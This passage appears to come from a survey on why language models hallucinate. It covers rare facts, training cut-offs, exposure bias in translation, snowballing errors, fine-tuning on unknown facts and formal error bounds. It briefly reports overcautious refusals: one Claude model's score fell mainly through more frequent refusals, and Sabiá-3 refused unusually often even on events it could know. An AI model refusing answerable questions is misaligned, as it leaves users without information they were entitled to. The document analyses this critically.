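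Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. The difference in recall was much larger. Without extended reasoning, the model recalled 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3% of the rare ones. Extended reasoning, in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers, raised these figures to about 96% and 83%.

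The test for recall is stricter than the test for storage, requiring four successes rather than one, so part of the gap between 94.5% and 63.3% comes from the definitions. The comparison between popular and rare facts is sounder because both groups went through the same tests. It implies that a large model's errors on rare Wikipedia facts are now mostly failures to retrieve facts it has stored. Smaller models still fail to store many facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the tested facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

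Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects, so Li, of Pine AI, asked about more obscure ones, including the research fields of computer scientists with as few as 10 citations. Li sorted 1,400 questions into seven tiers by which of six reference models could answer them, later dropped 89 as ambiguous or wrong, and tested 201 models. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6% overall and 67.4% on the sixth tier. On the seventh tier, whose questions none of the reference models could answer, the best systems scored only about 22% to 28%, and some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses.

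Among models with known sizes, a tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points. Release date made no detectable difference once Li had accounted for size. So newer small models may reason better than older ones without knowing more facts.

Some of this decline across tiers is inevitable because Li defined the hard questions as those that strong models had failed. The scoring also treats refusals the same as wrong answers. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, down from 73.5% for the earlier Opus 4.6, and Li attributes the drop mainly to more frequent refusals. Even so, the low scores on the last tier make it hard to argue that scale has closed the gap, although it has let models recall rarer facts.

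*LLMpedia* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion from encyclopedia articles written by GPT-5-mini. For 311 subjects with no Wikipedia page but with usable evidence elsewhere on the web, 57.6% of the claims were true, 0.6% were false and 41.8% were unverifiable. *LLMpedia* attributes the apparent weakness on rare subjects to problems with test coverage rather than to hallucination. That goes too far, because any of the unverifiable claims may be false, so the real share of false claims could be anywhere between 0.6% and 42.4%.

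When a model misses a rare fact, it often gives a more famous answer. Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk, who wrote a better-known novel with the same title. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) reports that, among Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, larger models were more accurate on multiple-choice questions but no less biased towards popular options. The bias was weaker but still present in GPT-4o, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

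### A change in the mix of questions

A model's error rate can rise sharply even if its answer to every question stays the same. Suppose that it gets 5% of questions about common facts wrong and 60% of questions about rare ones. If 90% of the questions are about common facts, the overall error rate is

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60% = 10.5%

If only half are, it is

0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 60% = 32.5%

This is a covariate shift, because P(x) has changed and the right answers have not. It could happen when a company tests a chatbot on general trivia and then offers it to local historians. The questions may all be of familiar kinds, and the model may have seen every fact in training. A developer who knows the error rate for each group can predict the new overall error rate without running another test, if the groups are uniform enough. A single average is not enough to make this prediction. Badhe, Shah and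 Kathrotia (2026) make a related complaint in their review, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that current evaluation practices obscure how models behave on rare facts.

Sun and colleagues' results show how much a model's score can depend on the mix of popular and obscure subjects in the questions. GPT-4 scored 41.7% on their film questions, a third of which came from each popularity group. Each group holds a third of the total popularity, so someone who asked about films and film people in proportion to how well known they are would see roughly this score. More than 98% of the films and people are in the least popular group, the tail, where GPT-4 scored 10.9%, so someone who picked entries from the database at random would see a score of about 11%.

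### Answers that change over time

The passing of time can cause a concept shift instead. A model learns from text written up to its knowledge cut-off, and people use it later, so it may give an answer that was right at the cut-off and has since become wrong. If a fifth of the answers to a set of questions change each year, and each answer is equally likely to change, then after two years the share that has gone out of date is

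1 − 0.8² = 36%

Facts that change after the training cut-off are riskier for a model than events that first occur after it. When a new prime minister takes office, many texts in the training data still support the previous answer, which the model may repeat. The training data has no outdated answer to a question about an election that had not yet taken place.

Two early benchmarks were designed around this problem. RealTimeQA (2022) published new questions about current news every week, and FreshQA (2023) grouped questions by how quickly their answers change. Both appeared when popular chatbots often had no access to search. Any fixed copy of their questions will eventually predate the training cut-off of newer models, so old scores are a poor guide to current systems.

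*TiEBe* (2025) tests models on notable events around the world and compares their accuracy across periods from 2015 to 2025. Accuracy dropped noticeably for events from 2023 to 2025, and most models refused more often. The models' training cut-offs fall within that period, ranging from 2023 for several models to August 2024 for Llama 4 Maverick. The average for the period therefore mixes events a model could have learned about with events it could not, and probably understates the drop at the cut-off.

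A model can give an outdated answer even when its training data include the newer one. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models, whose data end around 2023, on 18 recurring facts, each in three phrasings. Some answers were correct for 2023 and others had been correct in earlier years, so the models did not behave as if it were one particular year. One likely reason is that older answers appear more often in the data, since an office-holder from 2012 has had ten more years of coverage than one from 2022. Such errors would occur even on the day the training data ended, so they are not a case of distribution shift.

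### Finding the cut-off

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know when a model's training data end. They can read the developer's documentation, ask the model, test it on events with known dates, or measure how well it predicts versions of a text from different months. With the last method, the effective cut-off is the month whose version the model predicts best.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the training cutoff stated by the developer and the one given in the model's own answers with the dates when the benchmark detects a change in the model's results. These dates often disagree, and the benchmark can detect several changes for one model.

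| Model | Developer's date | Model's own claim | Changes detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April and August 2023 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | September 2022 | September 2023 and March 2024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | None | September 2023 | July 2024 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | None | October 2021 | February 2023 |

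All five models gave a cut-off date earlier than the last change the benchmark detected. A model's only information about its own training comes from its training data and instructions, and older texts may describe earlier models. The changes well before the official cut-off suggest that knowledge declines gradually as that date approaches. People keep writing about an event for years, so even major events from the last months before a cut-off have had little coverage, much like long-tail facts.

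The cut-off dates that developers state can also be too early. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know about events a few months after its stated cut-off. It recommends using the model's release date as a safe upper limit, unless the developer later adds newer information to its system prompt. *Re-Search* (2026) gives the example of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. DeepSeek's summary of the training content points to a cut-off of about May 2025, but an independent audit of the model's behaviour puts the effective cut-off at July 2025.

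Knowing the date is still less useful than knowing which facts the model has learned. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) tests this with 2,226 facts and several models, including GPT-5. For each fact, the researchers record whether the model claims to know it and, separately, whether it answers correctly. They compare accuracy on claimed and denied facts from the same period, so that a model can't score well merely by claiming to know fewer recent facts, which are harder. The intended use is in finance, where testing a trading strategy on past prices requires a model that hasn't already learned what happened next. A model's denial doesn't show this if it can answer the question anyway.

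### Ignorance and robustness

One can object that none of this is about robustness, because a system cannot report an event that its data do not contain. On this view, lower accuracy on missing facts shows only that the model lacks information, and researchers should keep the word "robustness" for cases where a model has the information it needs and still fails.

The objection is right about events after the training cut-off, since no model could do well on them without search. It applies less well to rare facts than it did in 2022. Gemini 3 Pro could complete most of the rare facts from Wikipedia when given the original passage, but missed many of them without it. A model that produces a fact in one context but not in another has the information, so these misses are failures of robustness even in the objector's narrow sense of the term.

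A model that lacks a fact can either say that it does not know or invent an answer. A robust model would abstain more often on unfamiliar questions, so that the answers it does give are about as reliable as its answers to familiar ones. The definition by Zhang, Wu and colleagues accepts such admissions of ignorance on shifted inputs.

By that standard, GPT-4 did better than Llama 2 on *Head-to-Tail*, but it was not fully robust. Among the questions it tried to answer, the share it got wrong rose from 37% for head questions to 46% for tail questions. Its wrong answers still fell from 23.3% of all head questions to 15.9% of all tail questions, because it declined to answer more often, though not often enough to make up for what it did not know. Instructions also affect the rate of wrong answers. In a check of 150 questions, ChatGPT's rate rose by 13 percentage points when Sun and colleagues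 removed the option to say "unsure".

Abstaining is also a failure when the model could have answered correctly. Sabiá-3, one of the models in *TiEBe*, refused to answer unusually often, even about events before its training cut-off. A fair test of robustness therefore has to count unnecessary refusals as well as false answers.

Outdated facts are harder to handle in this way. A question about the prime minister looks familiar, and the model's high confidence in its old answer may be justified. To respond well, the model would have to account for the fact that such answers change and that time has passed since its data ended. It could then give the old answer with its date. ChatGPT did something similar in an example from Wang and colleagues, replying that Russia had not attacked Kyiv as of its last update in September 2021. Wang and colleagues list the reply as a factual error, although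 the statement was true as dated and the date showed the user how old the information was.

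## Unfamiliar domains and mismatches between training and use

Researchers in machine translation linked hallucination to distribution shift before chatbots became popular. Translation is well suited to studying this link because judges can check the output against the source text. "Hallucination" also has a narrower meaning in this field, usually a fluent translation that is unrelated to the source, so ordinary mistranslations do not count.

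### A medical translator outside medicine

Müller, Rios and Sennrich (2019), in *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a German–English system on 1.1 million pairs of medical sentences. They tested it on medical text and on four other domains: software, law, the Koran and film subtitles. The system translated a German line meaning "But be subtle about it" as "Pharmacokinetic parameters are not significantly affected in patients with renal impairment".

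To find out how common this was, the first author judged 100 sentences per domain without knowing which system had produced them. A translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. On medical text, 2% of the translations were hallucinations, compared with an average of 35% in the other domains. Of the human reference translations mixed in as a control, 2% were also judged to be hallucinations, so the medical figure may be little more than noise in the judgments. There was only one judge, but that can hardly explain such a large gap between domains.

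An older statistical system, trained on the same data, hallucinated in only 4% of the unfamiliar sentences. It builds a translation from stored phrase pairs and has to account for every part of the source, so its errors tended to be clumsy English. Both systems did worse on unfamiliar text, but the kind of error depended on their design. Their BLEU scores, which measure word overlap, did not reflect this difference, averaging 11.8 and 11.7 outside medicine.

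Müller and colleagues explain that a neural translation system is a language model for English that also receives a representation of the German sentence but need not use it. If the German is unlike its training data, the system may in effect ignore it and produce likely English instead. For this system, likely English was medical English, so it turned a comparison with Chinese production into one with "a Chinese hamster ovary (CHO) cell".

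Unknown words are only part of the explanation. About 20% of the words in the software texts did not appear in the training data, slightly more than in the Koran and the subtitles, yet the software translations scored much higher.

### Exposure bias

Neural translation also involves a mismatch that has nothing to do with the topic. During training, the model predicts each word yₜ from the source x and the preceding words of a correct human translation, y₍<ₜ₎. Training minimises

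loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎)

A translation model is trained to predict each word from the preceding words of a human translation, but in use it has to predict from the words it has already written, some of which may be wrong. Researchers call this difference exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to correct preceding words. It is a distribution shift in the part of the input that the model supplies, and it can occur even when the source text is familiar.

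Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested whether exposure bias contributes to hallucination, using the same five domains and again training on medicine. They took a model with ordinary training and continued with minimum risk training, in which the model samples whole translations ỹ of its own and learns to make the bad ones less likely:

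risk = Σ P(ỹ | x) · Δ(ỹ, y)

Δ measures how far a sampled translation is from the human one, here as 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score. Because the model trains on its own output, the mismatch between training and use disappears. The table gives results with and without label smoothing, which discourages extreme confidence.

| Training | BLEU, medicine | BLEU, other domains | Hallucinations, other domains |
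|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.3 | 9.7 | 35% |
| Ordinary, then minimum risk | 58.4 | 10.2 | 29% |
| Ordinary with label smoothing | 58.9 | 11.2 | 33% |
| The same, then minimum risk | 58.8 | 12.0 | 26% |

Two native German speakers judged 500 out-of-domain translations from each system. They agreed only moderately, but the reductions in hallucination are statistically significant. On medical text, the familiar domain, the ordinary models hallucinated only 1% to 2% of the time, and minimum risk training made almost no difference to BLEU. Tests on familiar text alone would therefore have suggested that the method had little benefit.

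Wang and Sennrich also looked at how an error persists. They compared the probabilities that the ordinary model gave to the correct translation of an unfamiliar sentence and to a random medical sentence of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more likely over the first few words, but after that the two were about equally likely. Once a translation starts wrongly, the model's probabilities therefore do little to bring it back to the source. On familiar text, the correct translation's early advantage was much larger, so a wrong start was less likely.

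This is good evidence that exposure bias and unfamiliar input make each other worse, but weaker evidence about how much of the problem exposure bias causes. Minimum risk training removed about a fifth of the hallucinations at best, and some of that reduction may come from training on whole sentences instead of single words. Wang and Sennrich claim only that exposure bias is partly to blame, which seems right.

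In their factuality survey, Wang and colleagues use "exposure bias" to mean that a model favours content it met often in training. Their example is a model that identifies men and women correctly but does poorly with non-binary people. More balanced training data might correct this skew. The usual meaning, found in the translation literature, is that a model continues correct text in training but its own text in use, and more balanced data would not remove that difference. The survey lists exposure bias among errors that arise during generation, which fits the usual meaning but not a skew in the training data.

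### What large translation models changed

The 2019 and 2020 systems learned from a single domain. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro and colleagues tested the M2M models, which learned from 7.5 billion sentence pairs from the web in 100 languages. Across 18 translation directions, the models did not consistently hallucinate more on medical text than on Wikipedia text. In directions with little training data, the largest model hallucinated on 1.0% of the Wikipedia sentences and 0.6% of the medical ones. In directions with plenty of data, it did not hallucinate on either.

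Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that domain shift affects such models less because their training data already cover many domains. This is plausible, though they did not test it by removing the medical text. Their rates come from automatic detectors set to flag only clear cases, so the fall from 35% to 0.6% is not a reliable measure of progress. The comparison between the two kinds of text is sound because the same detectors were used on both.

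Hallucination rates still depended heavily on the amount of data for each language. In translation between English and other languages, the largest M2M model hallucinated in an average of 11.2% of translations for languages with little data and 0.03% for those with a moderate amount. The median for the low-data group was only 2.2%, so a few languages raised the average considerably. SMaLL100, a model with less than a thirtieth of the parameters, averaged 2.4% in the same group. Its developers sampled all language pairs equally, but they also gave it a different architecture, so the balanced data may not be the only reason for the lower rate.

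General language models now do much of the translation, but few researchers have examined their hallucinations in this task, according to *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of translation into Irish. The existing research fits the same pattern. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes natural hallucinations as so rare that collecting enough examples required translating huge amounts of text. Fine-tuning the models to prefer sound translations over hallucinated ones cut the hallucination rate by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages not included in the fine-tuning.

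*Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) found hallucinations to be prevalent in translations into English from Dinka and Kanuri, two African languages with very little data. Some output was unrelated to the source, and many hallucinations had religious themes, perhaps because religious texts make up much of the available writing in these languages.

The pattern also appears outside translation. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five models on questions in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. Hallucination rates were higher in the languages with less data and highest in Icelandic, where up to 60% of the smallest model's answers contained a hallucination. The study counted hallucinations with classifiers trained on artificial examples, and these classifiers may also be less accurate in Icelandic.

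### Snowballing within one answer

A chatbot's answer can go wrong in the way Wang and Sennrich describe for translations. In snowballing, the model makes an early mistake and then adds further false statements that fit it. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that the same model rejects some of these later statements when asked about them separately.

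"How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball" tests models on three sets of 500 yes/no questions that take several steps to answer. The questions are whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time, so they had to choose an answer in a single prediction, before working through any of the steps, and explained it afterward. In one case GPT-4 wrote that 9,677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, but in a new conversation it said that 13 is not a factor of 9,677.

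The "rejected" columns in the table show how often the model recognised the false claim from its explanation in a new conversation. All figures are percentages.

| Questions | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: claims rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 67.8 | 36.9 | 74.8 | 92.5 |
| Senators | 30.6 | 64.1 | 87.0 | 74.3 |
| Flights | 82.0 | 96.6 | 88.4 | 94.3 |

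(The 64.1 comes from the paper's own count, 98 of 153. The paper prints 68.6%, which also raises its average for ChatGPT slightly.)

These error rates are weak evidence of how often the model errs on ordinary questions. Every number in the first set is prime, but only about 11% of the numbers in that range are, so "No" would usually be a good guess. The test of recognition has a similar weakness. Because a prime number has no factors to find, the right reply to each follow-up question about a factor is "No". A model that tends to say "No" would pass without doing any arithmetic. The results for flights are harder to dismiss, because the model could check the answer against a list in the prompt.

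Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question cut the average error rate from 60.1% to 9.4% for ChatGPT and from 83.4% to 3.9% for GPT-4. The models evidently had the ability to answer correctly and only needed to work through the steps first. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors contained a snowballed claim, so step-by-step reasoning made early mistakes rarer but not much easier to recover from. Making the sampling more random hardly helped.

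Reasoning models write out intermediate steps by default, so they don't commit to an answer early, as this experiment requires, and the original error rates describe only older models. An early mistake in a long chain of reasoning could still lead to others unless the model has also been trained to go back and correct itself. Zhang and colleagues recommended this kind of training in 2023, after seeing GPT-4 correct itself in only a limited number of cases.

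Snowballing is less clearly a mismatch between training and use than the paper suggests. Zhang and colleagues think exposure bias is the likely cause, but the training data must also contain many examples of people defending wrong answers, and a model that writes "No" and then argues for it may be imitating them. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) offers an explanation that needs no mismatch, in which words already in the context strengthen the association with a wrong continuation. The remedy depends on the cause. Training on the model's own output should help if unfamiliar beginnings are the problem, but a model that has learned to be consistent with its earlier answers needs examples in which a wrong start is followed by a correction.

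### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Another mismatch can arise between pretraining and fine-tuning. The people who write fine-tuning examples can draw on facts that the model did not learn in pretraining. When an example's answer relies on such a fact, fine-tuning trains the model to answer confidently without any basis, and it may then do the same with users.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this suspicion on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They first asked the pretrained model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and labelled a fact Unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They divided the Known facts into three grades by how reliably the model produced them. Then they fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of Unknown facts, and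 tested it on other questions.

The model learned Unknown facts much more slowly than Known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when accuracy on new questions peaked, it had learned most of the Known examples and few of the Unknown ones. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes the model had learned all the examples, and with a dataset that was half Known and half Unknown, its accuracy had fallen from 43.0% to 38.8%. Long training on the Known examples alone caused hardly any decline, so the Unknown ones were responsible.

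Gekhman and colleagues summarise the effect in a linear formula, where K and U are the numbers of Known and Unknown examples that the model has learned and N is the size of the dataset:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · K/N − 8.3 · U/N

The formula is approximate. For the half-and-half dataset after 50 passes, it gives an accuracy of 36.4% instead of the measured 38.8%. It shows that learning an Unknown example lowers accuracy about as much as learning a Known one raises it. For kinds of question that did not appear in fine-tuning, both effects had the same direction but were less than half as large. Fine-tuning a model on the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make its answers about who founded a company less accurate.

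Accuracy also fell on facts that the model had known well. A model fine-tuned only on Unknown facts scored 95.6% on the best-known facts at its peak and 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Gekhman and colleagues think that the model learns a habit of answering without a basis. Forgetting would also lower these scores, and accuracy alone is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. A habit would explain the effect on unrelated questions, but forgetting might affect those too.

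Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, give better evidence for a habit, because they look at what the wrong answers are. Their idea is that a model can't learn the right response to each unfamiliar example, so it learns the single distribution of responses that fits all of them best:

P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ), summed over the unfamiliar examples

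Here sᵢ is the target response for example i, and L is the training loss. The model then defaults to this blind guess when a user asks about something unfamiliar.

In one experiment, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, arranged so that the correct answer to every unfamiliar question was B or C. On familiar new questions, the model mostly favoured the correct answer. As the new questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards half B and half C. For a second model, whose unfamiliar training examples had answers spread evenly over A to D, the predictions moved towards an even spread.

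The same result held for trivia questions, in a more useful form. When the unfamiliar training examples were labelled "I don't know", the model gave that reply more often as questions became less familiar. When the same number of "I don't know" labels were assigned at random, it abstained about equally often however familiar the question was. Which training questions have the label therefore matters more than how many do.

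Reinforcement learning worked similarly. Kang and colleagues gave the model 2 points for a correct answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. If abstaining also cost 3, the model guessed, since it had nothing to lose. If abstaining cost nothing, answering was worthwhile only when

2p − 3(1 − p) > 0, that is, when the probability p of being right is above 0.6

and the model increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions.

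People seldom have time to score every long answer, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to do it. The reward model must also score statements about unfamiliar facts, and if its training data gave such statements high scores, it will tend to reward inventions. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a cautious reward model on text from the same base model, whose statements about unfamiliar subjects are mostly wrong and so get low scores. Fine-tuning with an ordinary reward model raised the share of true facts in plot summaries from 45% to 54%, and the cautious one raised it to 80%. For biographies, the share rose from 47% to 53% with the ordinary model and to 64% with the cautious one.

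Gekhman and colleagues also tried "I don't know" labels on the 50% of examples that were Unknown. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43.0% to 36.3%, and wrong answers fell from 57.0% to 22.4%. For most uses this is an improvement, though the model declined to answer some questions it could have got right.

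Both studies have the same limitation as evidence about distribution shift. They call a fact unknown or unfamiliar if the pretrained model fails to produce it, but this could happen because the fact was missing from the training data, because it was rare, or because the question was hard. The experiments show what models do when they lack an answer, without distinguishing between these causes.

The main finding has some independent support. Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model, but they cite Ren and colleagues (2024), who reached similar results with multiple-choice questions and shorter training, and they report that the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model already knew. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) criticizes earlier work for mixing different types of knowledge and mostly testing short questions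 answered from memory, and tries to separate the types. It also cites Sun et al. (2025), who found that a newly learned answer becomes more likely even in irrelevant contexts. That would mean some of these hallucinations happen because the model gives a newly learned answer to other questions, in addition to any general tendency to guess.

### Medicine and law: unfamiliar or just harder?

Professional users want to know whether a model makes more mistakes in their field than elsewhere. The survey by Wang and colleagues includes an early comparison from a study that trained Llama-2-Chat for factual accuracy. The model scored 74.8% on biographies and 63.6% on medical questions before this training, and 83.1% and 68.2% after it. These scores are too old to describe current systems, and the original gap of 11 points may reflect either unfamiliar material or harder questions.

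Müller and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing the translation system trained on medicine alone with a second one trained on all five domains, a method similar to the one Calderon and colleagues later used. The table shows BLEU scores. The last two columns are calculated from the others, and the final one compares each domain with the second system's score on medical text, 61.4.

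| Test domain | Trained on medicine only | Trained on all five domains | Gain from training on the domain | Remaining gap to medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 25.3 | 62.3 | 37.0 | −0.9 |
| Software | 17.1 | 44.7 | 27.6 | 16.7 |
| Subtitles | 3.4 | 18.5 | 15.1 | 42.9 |
| Koran | 1.1 | 15.9 | 14.8 | 45.5 |

Unfamiliarity explained the whole gap for law. Legal text is repetitive and formal, and once the system had trained on some, it translated law as well as medicine. Most of the gap remained for the Koran and the subtitles. Müller and colleagues conclude from this control that the other domains are not inherently more difficult, but their figures support that only for law. Some of the remaining gap may exist because BLEU gives free translations low scores. The second system also had several times as much training data, but more data alone probably did not produce the gains, because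 its score on medicine did not improve.

Researchers outside the companies cannot retrain a commercial chatbot without its medical data, but they can ask it the same medical questions twice, once from memory and once with a passage that contains the answer. If the errors disappear when the passage is there, the model lacked the knowledge or could not recall it. If they remain, the questions are hard in themselves, or the model reads medical text badly.

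"Medicine" may also be too broad a label for such a test, because a system that translates a research article about a disease well could still fail on a patient's description of the symptoms. Guerreiro and colleagues found no extra hallucination on medical texts, but those texts were mainly papers and news articles about COVID-19. In *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?*, medical conversation was the domain most prone to hallucination in the weakest languages, and in many cases the entire output was invented. Conversation may be harder to translate because it is informal and provides little context, and it may also be rarer in the training data.

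## Errors that arise without distribution shift

The translation and fine-tuning studies traced errors to differences between training and use. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that a pretrained model will make false statements even if its training text contains no errors and the test questions come from the same distribution as that text. They argue that false statements persist through later training because most tests reward guessing.

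### Writing is at least as hard as judging

The proof compares writing a text with judging whether a finished text is valid, which should be easier. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of plausible but false ones. The training distribution p assigns zero probability to every text in E. The model's error rate, err, is the total probability that its own distribution p̂ assigns to E.

In the judging task, half of the examples come from p and half are random picks from E. The language model can do this task too. It accepts a text if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of texts in E, and rejects it otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of examples that it misjudges (the subscript stands for "is it valid"), then

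err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of false ones, which is small when a question has one right answer and hundreds of wrong ones. The last term is δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of texts that the model accepts. This is the difference between how often the model writes such texts and how often they occur in the training distribution.

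The proof treats the two kinds of misjudgment separately. A false text that the model accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the judging task, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv. The second kind is a valid text that the model rejects. If δ is small, the model must give the texts it rejects about as much total probability as they have in the training distribution. The valid ones among them each have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they have at most |V|/|E|, and the rest goes to false texts.

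As an example, take statements about the birthdays of 1,000 people who come up equally often. There are 1,000 true statements and 364,000 false ones. Suppose that a model has learned 800 of the birthdays and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates for the other 200 people. It then gives each date for those 200 a probability of 1/365,000, just under the threshold of 1/364,000, so it rejects their true birthdays along with the false ones. It misjudges a fifth of the true examples and none of the false ones, which makes err_iiv 0.1. δ is zero, and the bound is

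err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 19.7%

The model's actual error rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

The model could avoid all these errors by never mentioning the 200 people. It would then write only accepted texts, compared with 80% in the training distribution, so δ would rise to 0.2 and the bound would fall below zero. But it would predict real text poorly, because a fifth of that text is about those people.

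Pretraining discourages that solution. Kalai and colleagues show that if the probability of every accepted text is multiplied by a factor s, and all probabilities are then rescaled to total 1, δ equals the size of the slope of the training loss at s = 1. If δ is not zero, a small change in s lowers the loss, so δ should be close to zero once training has settled at a minimum.

Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of calibration, but it differs from calibration in the usual sense, which is the kind that matters to a user. A model that declined to discuss the 200 people could judge its own chances of being right perfectly and still have a large δ.

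### The floor set by facts that appear once

err_iiv is hard to calculate for a real model, so Kalai and colleagues also derive a bound from a quantity that can be counted in the training data. The bound builds on an estimate by Alan Turing that I. J. Good published in 1953. In a random sample, the share of draws whose value appears exactly once is close to the probability that the next draw will be a new value.

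Let N be the number of training examples, each a question with a response, and let sr, the singleton rate, be the number of questions that the data answer exactly once, divided by N. If every question has at least m wrong answers, then with a probability of at least 99%

err ≥ sr − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The correction terms reduce this lower bound, especially for smaller training sets. With m = 364 and δ = 0, the bound is 18.0% for 100 million training examples and 7.7% for one million, and the formula gives no useful bound for 100,000.

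The 20% is a share of training examples, not of people. If 100 examples mention one celebrity 80 times and 20 other people once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people appear only once. The model may have memorised all the facts that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. Their number only indicates how many facts the sample missed.

For large collections, the bound is almost as high as possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple model that memorises every answer in the data, abstains as often as the training text does, and otherwise guesses at random. Its δ is zero, and its error rate is at most slightly above the singleton rate.

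### What the theorems assume

The singleton bound extends an earlier result by two of the same researchers, Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. In a simplified form, the earlier result is

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − small terms

The table compares what the two bounds assume.

| | Kalai and Vempala | Kalai and colleagues |
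|---|---|---|
| Task | Writing without a prompt | Answering questions from the same distribution as in training |
| "I don't know" | Left out | Allowed, and never an error |
| Training data | Independent, error-free documents with at most one fact each | Independent, error-free pairs of questions and responses |
| Facts | Far more false statements than true ones; no unseen statement much likelier than the others | One correct answer per question, random and unrelated to other answers, with one way to write it |
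| Calibration | Across the whole range of probabilities | At a single threshold |

The main inequality assumes only that the training distribution is error-free. Kalai and colleagues expect real training text to produce more errors because it contains mistakes.

Because of its assumption about facts, the singleton bound applies only to arbitrary ones, such as who ate what for lunch last Tuesday. A model can learn the rule behind a sum, so there is no statistical reason for it to get sums wrong. Kalai and Vempala also see no statistical reason for a model to invent references, because most publications appear several times on the web. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause, which is plausible but not covered by their theorem.

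The same goes for errors of faithfulness. When a summary contradicts its source, a program with access to the source could in principle detect the error and discard the summary, so missing facts do not make these errors inevitable.

*Innovation* (2026) examines how the 2023 result depends on its assumptions. In one version, the error term grows with the size of the training collection, and the bound becomes vacuous once the collection is large enough. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by also assuming that all unseen statements have the same expected probability in future text. Real facts don't satisfy this assumption exactly. If someone eats the same lunch every day, some unseen statements about their lunches are much more likely than others, and a model that learns the habit will make fewer errors than the bound implies.

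### When the model is the problem

Missing facts are one reason for a high err_iiv. Another is that the model cannot represent the pattern it needs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of…" and "He lost it and was completely out of…" with "her mind" or "his mind". Both sentences break off after "out of", so the model cannot distinguish them and must be wrong at least half the time, no matter how often both appeared in training.

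Letter counting is a more recent case. When asked in ten trials how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, but the correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, not as separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, spells the word out first and counts correctly.

This error could look like a failure on unfamiliar input, since few people write about the number of Ds in a company's name. Kalai and colleagues accept that distribution shift could contribute, but they consider the model the more important factor because R1 succeeds and probably had similar training data. That inference is reasonable, though R1's additional reasoning training may have made such exercises more familiar to it.

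"Why Language Models Hallucinate" lists distribution shift as a separate cause of errors. For example, a model asked "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" may answer the more common version of the riddle instead. The paper also lists two causes that don't require a shift. Models can repeat falsehoods from their training text, and some problems, such as breaking a secure code, are too hard for any practical program.

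### Why right-or-wrong grading favours guessing

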